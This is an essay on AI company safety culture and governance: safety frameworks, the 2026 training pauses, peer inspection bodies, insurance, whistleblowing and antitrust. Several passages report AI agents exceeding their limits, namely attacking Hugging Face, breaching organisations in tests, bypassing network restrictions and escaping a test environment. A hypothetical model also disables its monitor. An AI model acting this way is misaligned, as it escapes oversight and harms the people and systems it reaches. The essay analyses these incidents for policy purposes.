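### What AI companies have put in writing

Outsiders can seldom survey AI companies' staff, so they rate the companies' documents instead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of which came from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

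Some of these low scores may reflect how new the field is. For example, no company yet knows how to specify reliable safeguards against losing control of a model. But newness is a poor excuse for the low scores on governance, a category that covers risk culture, audits, board oversight and who makes decisions. A company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific breakthrough. The median governance score was 20 percent, though a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every point would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

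A written framework is only indirect evidence of culture. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, so a careful company with a vague document would score too low, and a company that ignored its own well-written document would score too high. Companies have also revised their frameworks since then. Even so, the ratings show how much discretion the companies have kept. Most say that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, which makes it nearly impossible to show that they have broken a promise.

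### Promises that depend on rivals

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that the companies' standards could then fall together. The clearest example is in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, where the company says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

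The reasoning is sensible in some cases. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, one company's refusal to help prevents less harm. But the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on the least careful developer. In the race model, if OpenAI had a safety level of 0.7 and a rival released a dangerous system at 0.3, the clause could allow OpenAI to drop towards 0.3, though not below it. A law with a fixed minimum of 0.5 would require both companies to stay at or above that level.

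Anthropic made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

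Under the race model, a company should do nearly the same thing, because taking precautions without a lead only lets a rival win. Anthropic can argue that the world would be no safer if it stopped and a more careless company took its place. But the pledge was valuable mainly because it committed Anthropic to restraint even when restraint would hurt its business. The pledge no longer applies in a close race, which is when competition threatens safety most.

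This is the best evidence that competition can weaken even a relatively strong safety culture, since Anthropic scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. California's law was already in force, but it did not prevent the change because it lets companies rewrite their frameworks.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the change to Anthropic's policy, several companies did hold back. On 18 August OpenAI said that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it had paused some of the training that prepares its models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July and described its response a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

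OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after another agent got round network restrictions during training. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

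| Decision | What the company gave up | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training focused on deployment (August) | Two weeks of that training; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training and outside cyber tests (August) | Several weeks of some kinds of training | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
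| OpenAI pauses work with tools for its most capable models (September) | Training time, with no fixed end date | An agent had got round network restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The revenue from an October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The August pauses probably required little sacrifice. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause may not have delayed any product. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, the day after describing its own pause.

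OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much better evidence of restraint that costs money. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model ability. Google announced a new model two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. In the simple race model, a developer that has just fallen behind takes fewer precautions, but OpenAI held back its next model.

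The decision still had commercial advantages. Businesses give AI agents access to their email, files and payments, and few would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The race model leaves out the customers a company loses after an accident, which may be why it mispredicts OpenAI's decision. The findings on Responsible Care suggest that such restraint will be more common when a fault would hurt the company itself. An AI model that worked perfectly for customers but gave slightly too much help to someone building a weapon would be a harder test of that restraint.

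All four decisions in the table also followed a discovered failure. A good safety culture requires stopping work after a failure, and BP repeatedly failed to learn from its accidents. But a company that stops only after a failure relies on the first one being small.

### Who offered to slow down

The chief executives' public statements suggest which kinds of restraint they will accept even if their rivals don't. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Losing months of development would cost far more than evaluators, and the proposal for a slower pace depended on other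 companies agreeing.

Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). An industry norm of slowing down would have to bind Meta too, and peer pressure had not persuaded its chief executive.

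Employees put pressure on the companies from inside with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence that employees, as well as outsiders and a few executives, are concerned about the speed of AI development. But it does the employer no harm unless its signers are ready to refuse work or resign. They do have some influence, because AI companies compete hard for skilled staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already backed out of a second political donation after employees protested, but getting a company to give up its competitive position is much harder.

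### Whether the companies feared regulation

The 2026 pauses are weaker evidence for culture because the companies also had reasons to fear the law. California's law made the pauses partly a legal duty, to the extent that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks called for stopping unsafe work. The European Commission's enforcement powers had also taken effect about two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause.

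The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the industry, an official there confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack. A company under this scrutiny would want to look careful even if its managers cared only about profit.

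President Trump, however, had dismissed the idea of AI guardrails by mid-September, and on 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. A company that worried only about new federal rules would have had little reason to shelve its next flagship model. Fear of Washington is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but California, Europe, the investigators and the possibility of lawsuits could still have influenced the decision.

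We could rule out fear of regulation as a motive only if a company gave up a profitable model before anything had gone wrong, when no authority could have punished it for going ahead. None of the 2026 decisions fits that description. Neither does INPO, since the nuclear industry organised itself partly to head off stricter government action, according to The Nation. If the threat of law is part of why companies enforce norms on one another, a government that promised never to regulate AI would weaken those norms too.

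## What a culture-level alternative would require

Anyone who wants norms to do most of what law does has to explain why companies would follow them when breaking them is profitable. Experience in the nuclear, aviation and finance industries suggests eight conditions for this, and an outsider could check whether AI meets each one.

| Condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| A shared cost when one member fails | Whether rivals lose money or customers after one company's accident |
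| Inspection by competent peers | Whether inspectors can examine unreleased models and publish their findings |
| A sanction that hurts | Whether the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the norm |
| Error reporting without blame | Whether staff file reports and other companies receive the lessons |
| Staff who can refuse or disclose without ruin | What happened to the careers of those who did |
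| Customers, insurers and investors who reward restraint | Whether careful companies pay less for insurance or capital |
| Reach across borders | Whether Chinese and American developers accept the same inspections |
| A measure of culture | Whether outsiders can run the same survey at every company |

### When one company's accident costs them all

Companies have a reason to police one another if one company's accident harms them all. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The article argues that AI companies are also vulnerable to one another's accidents.

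A catastrophe could lead to harsh laws for every AI developer, but AI companies, unlike power companies, can also win customers from a rival that has a smaller failure.

A legislature could create a shared cost by making developers contribute to the damages from one another's accidents, as reactor owners must. But the nuclear precedent isn't encouraging. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Congress added this obligation in 1975, yet the industry set up no effective body to police itself until after Three Mile Island. Companies seem to be motivated much less by a bill they may never have to pay than by an actual accident.

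### Inspectors and sanctions

INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, borrows engineers from other power companies. An AI company would be reluctant to allow this, because a rival's engineer who examined an unreleased model could learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators avoid the problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). So competent outside inspectors exist, though AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

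Inspectors also need to be able to publish unfavorable findings. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that evaluators control their own technical conclusions, while a separate security reviewer decides which details are too dangerous to release. The public version would still record the conclusion and the reasons for any cuts, so that withholding dangerous details wouldn't also hide embarrassing results.

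Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something close to a peer body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in a July 2026 essay, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said how it would punish a member.

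The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA gets its power from law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, a member that dislikes a decision can leave, which a brokerage firm can't do without giving up its business.

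### A model of pledges and penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) extended Han's earlier race model, in which careless developers move faster but risk a setback. In the new version, two developers can agree before the race to take precautions in every round. If both agree and one cheats, the other can slow the cheater down, but this also slows itself. An outside institution could also punish the cheater. If either developer refuses the agreement, nobody punishes carelessness.

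In the table below, careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and have a 60 percent chance of a setback. A careful developer that wins alone at normal speed earns 100 per round. The figures follow from the model's settings but include only the final prize.

| What happens | First developer earns | Second developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both pledge and keep the pledge | 50 | 50 |
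| No pledge, and both are careless | 30 | 30 |
| The second cheats and escapes punishment | 0 | 60 |
| The second cheats; punishment costs it 1 unit of speed and the first 0.3 | 70 | 0 |
| The second cheats; punishment costs each of them 1 unit of speed | 0 | 20 |

Without punishment, a cheat earns 60 instead of 50, so the pledge is worthless. If punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful developer can still move at 0.7, the careful developer overtakes the cheat and wins. But if the careful developer has to stop altogether to impose the punishment, the cheat still gets the prize. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive under these conditions. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one effective penalty.

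*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews models of cooperation in which players who pledge falsely disappear from the population if the compensation they would owe is large enough. An AI peer body could apply this by holding a deposit from each member to cover that compensation.

Like the earlier model, this one leaves out harm to the public and assumes that developers race in pairs, that they copy whoever earns more, and that precautions take time and money. It covers only races for a large prize that comes soon. It also assumes that each developer can see whether the other cheated, the assumption that fits AI worst.

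A developer that never pledges goes unpunished. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage because nobody has to measure the risk in advance to decide whether a rule is needed. Developers still have a reason to pledge, because pledge-keepers also become careless when they meet a refuser. Each then earns 30 instead of 50, and over many races developers learn to pledge. But the real race for powerful AI may not repeat many times, and a round in which everyone is careless could end in catastrophe.

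### Reporting errors without blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their errors, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, where analysts read each one, sometimes call the sender for details, and then remove anything that would identify the sender. The analysts warn the industry about urgent dangers and put many of the reports in a public database.

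The FAA gives people a reason to report. If it learns of a violation another way, it won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent and they reported it to NASA within 10 days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received around two million reports. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how common an error is, but they can reveal a problem before it kills anyone.

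AI has nothing comparable for individual staff. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information, and California requires companies to report critical incidents, but an engineer who nearly caused an incident has no neutral body to tell. Unlike a pilot, an AI engineer has no licence to lose, but the employer could fire them or sue them for revealing trade secrets. Companies could promise not to fire or sue staff for reports to an agreed body. A law would offer better protection, because a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing report.

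### Staff who can disclose without ruin

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ reported that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he said the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

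OpenAI denied retaliating. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduced, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's employees probably can't either. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence may decide to tell METR less. An independent arbitrator who could examine the evidence in private would help whichever side is telling the truth.

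The nuclear industry relies partly on law to protect workers who raise safety concerns. Federal rules forbid plant operators to punish them, and the NRC can fine an operator that does. California's AI law protects employees who take warnings about catastrophic risk to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover talking to an outside evaluator. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections, according to Tam's *United States*.

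Employees can resign instead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that drew lawmakers' attention. But someone who resigns no longer sees what the company is doing, so a culture that depends on resignations gradually loses the people best placed to object.

### Insurers, customers and investors

An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance can also make a company careless because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout argues that the insurer's influence is most likely to outweigh moral hazard for rare catastrophes, because managers tend to neglect those risks. He works for an AI insurance company, which could profit from his proposals, though he says it did not fund the research.

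Suppose a developer pays an annual premium of 2 percent for $20 billion of coverage, roughly the most that commercial insurers can provide, according to Trout. If a good inspection cut the premium by a quarter, the developer would save $100 million a year, 100 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's law. An insurer could therefore impose a much larger sanction than the state does, without having to prove anything in court.

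More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some commercial liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one company's AI failure, but not a flaw in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once (as relayed by the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence). An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect for it. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should demand precautions such as adversarial testing instead of excluding AI.

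Trout wants the main developers to own a specialised insurer jointly, as American nuclear operators do. Each would then lose money through another's carelessness, creating the shared cost that AI mostly lacks. He doesn't expect this to happen without a law requiring insurance, because overconfident founders are the least likely to buy enough of it. The cover would still run out in a true catastrophe. For example, a $20 billion policy would pay for a tenth of $200 billion in damage.

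Customers reward some kinds of restraint. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. This is plausible when the danger is to the customer, such as an agent that might delete their files, but much less plausible when the danger is to other people. Customers bought diesel cars, for example, even though the exhaust harmed others.

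Investors could ask for evidence of safety before they buy shares. Clubic reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggested that companies may be acting cautiously because they are about to face the financial markets. But investors who buy at those valuations are also counting on rapid growth, so it's unclear whether they would reward a company for delaying a product.

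### How a norm spreads between countries

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the spread of a norm. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once roughly a third of all countries have done so, by their estimate, others follow quickly because they want to look respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Some countries matter more than others, because a norm achieves little if the countries that do most of the harm reject it.

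The norm against antipersonnel landmines spread unusually fast. Six organisations started an international campaign in October 1992. By May 1997 about 60 governments supported a ban, and 122 signed a treaty that December, just over five years after the campaign began. Yet the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries near Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026. Rivalry can therefore reverse a norm that seemed settled, even one written into a treaty.

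AI can change a lot in five years. ChatGPT did not exist in December 2021, and by the summer of 2026 about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of any given AI ability falls about tenfold in a year. If that continued for five years, an ability that cost $10 million to use would cost $100. Many more people could then afford it, and they would have to accept a norm against misusing it.

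Governments and companies have begun to state shared norms for AI. In November 2026, Canada and five other countries endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges. The six countries that endorsed the call are far short of a third of the world and do not include the two that matter most, the United States and China.

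The best precedent for peer inspection among rival countries is the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Power companies founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it sends teams of engineers to inspect members' plants, including those in Russia and China. These operators had little to lose by admitting foreign inspectors, because plants in different countries rarely compete. But China and the United States both regard AI as a source of national power, so each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

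In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. But Chinese and American developers can't check whether the other side keeps its commitments. A norm about something both sides could observe, such as publishing a safety report with each new model, would have a better chance of being followed than one about training done in secret.

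### Whether a government can order a culture

Since 2002, Norwegian regulations have required offshore oil companies to encourage a sound health, safety and environment culture. In November 2004, gas blew out of a well beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform. Nobody died, but the regulator found serious failings in how Statoil had planned and supervised the work, and the company paid a fine of 80 million kroner. The rule had not prevented these failings, though one accident can't show whether it helped elsewhere. It is much easier for an inspector to show that a company skipped a risk assessment than that its culture was unsound.

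In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement that it expects operators to maintain a positive safety culture. The statement lists nine traits of such a culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. It isn't a binding rule, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude. But when a plant performs badly enough, the agency can examine whether its culture is a cause. It can also enforce the rule against punishing workers who raise concerns, which protects one of the nine traits.

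The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies should also not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

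A company could satisfy much of this on paper. If it wrote and ran its own survey, it could choose easy questions, and nobody could compare the results with a rival's. The Banking Standards Board, which British banks funded after a series of scandals, addressed this by asking staff at many banks the same questions each year. Something similar could work for the handful of frontier developers. But a safety team may have only a dozen members, who are unlikely to feel anonymous if the results are broken down by team. Outsiders would also need to compare the answers with events, such as what happened to people who reported faults.

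Governments can therefore require surveys and forbid retaliation, but they can't make a manager want to hear bad news.

### Antitrust law and the danger of a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI development could look like a violation, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it. A plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development, filing on 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace (Hetzscholdt 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

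Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

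Much of what a peer body does may already be legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, developers could probably share descriptions of dangerous faults. But Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether developers may agree on the pace of development or release dates. Bergmayer told Clubic that the companies would have been wiser to talk about joint safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence.

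Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors judge the safety of one another's products. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel was selling a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the market leader sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code. He helped arrange a letter from the committee implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. An AI peer body could similarly harm a small developer by finding its model dangerous on weak evidence. It could also protect its members by agreeing on a low standard, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

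Some critics see the request for an exemption as an attempt to build such a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

Supporters can reply that careful design would reduce the danger. Inspectors who don't work for any member could make the decisions and publish their criteria. Any developer could join, with fees that depend on its size. The body could decide whether a model passes a test without discussing when anyone should release one. Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies, so that no single group of companies controls the standard. But developers might then choose the most lenient body, and Ball relies on the government to supervise the bodies. Most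 of these safeguards depend on the companies' willingness to keep them, unless a public authority can hear an appeal.

### When the leading company leaves

Suppose five developers create a peer inspection body. Each deposits $500 million, which it forfeits if it ignores a decision or leaves. At Birch, one of the smaller members, the inspectors find that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. They tell Birch to hold the model back for three months while the company fixes the fault.

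| Step | What the body can do by itself | Where it needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Examine models and records that Birch agreed to show it | To compel Birch to hand over records it has hidden, and to protect an employee who reveals them |
| Ordering the delay | Let independent inspectors decide | To make clear that the order isn't an illegal agreement among rivals |
| Making Birch comply | Keep its deposit | Only if Birch refuses and gives up the deposit |
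| Warning other members | Describe the fault without naming Birch | Probably not at all |
| Keeping the leader in | Keep its deposit and publish its departure | To make leaving cost more than staying |

Birch would lose $100 million in sales for each month of delay, or $300 million in all. That is less than its deposit, so it complies. No government has to intervene, and the other members learn about a fault they may share.

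Aspen, the leading company, reads the warning and realises that its next model has the same fault. If Aspen stays, it must delay the model for three months at a cost of $1 billion a month, or $3 billion in total. If it leaves, it forfeits $500 million and perhaps pays another $100 million for insurance. Aspen announces that it has excellent safety procedures of its own, leaves, and releases the model.

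The body could have asked for a deposit of more than $3 billion, but then Aspen might never have joined. Aspen's employees could object to its leaving the body, and some customers might go elsewhere, but those losses would have to total about $2.4 billion for Aspen to stay. The remaining members are now losing customers to Aspen, and Birch is questioning its decision to wait. In Han and colleagues' model, the careful developers would respond to a refuser by becoming careless too.

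A law could change Aspen's calculation by requiring every large developer to pass an approved inspection before selling its models. If Aspen earned $12 billion a year in the countries with such a law, leaving the peer body would put all of that at risk. The law could leave the technical standards and inspections to the peer body, much as the insurance requirement for nuclear plants leaves most of that work to INPO.

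Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with some of these features. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge could do so only if the model posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and the fault in Aspen's model might not meet that standard. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reports. Aspen would have to admit the evaluators even if it didn't belong to the peer body, but a developer that trained and sold its models entirely in China would not have to.
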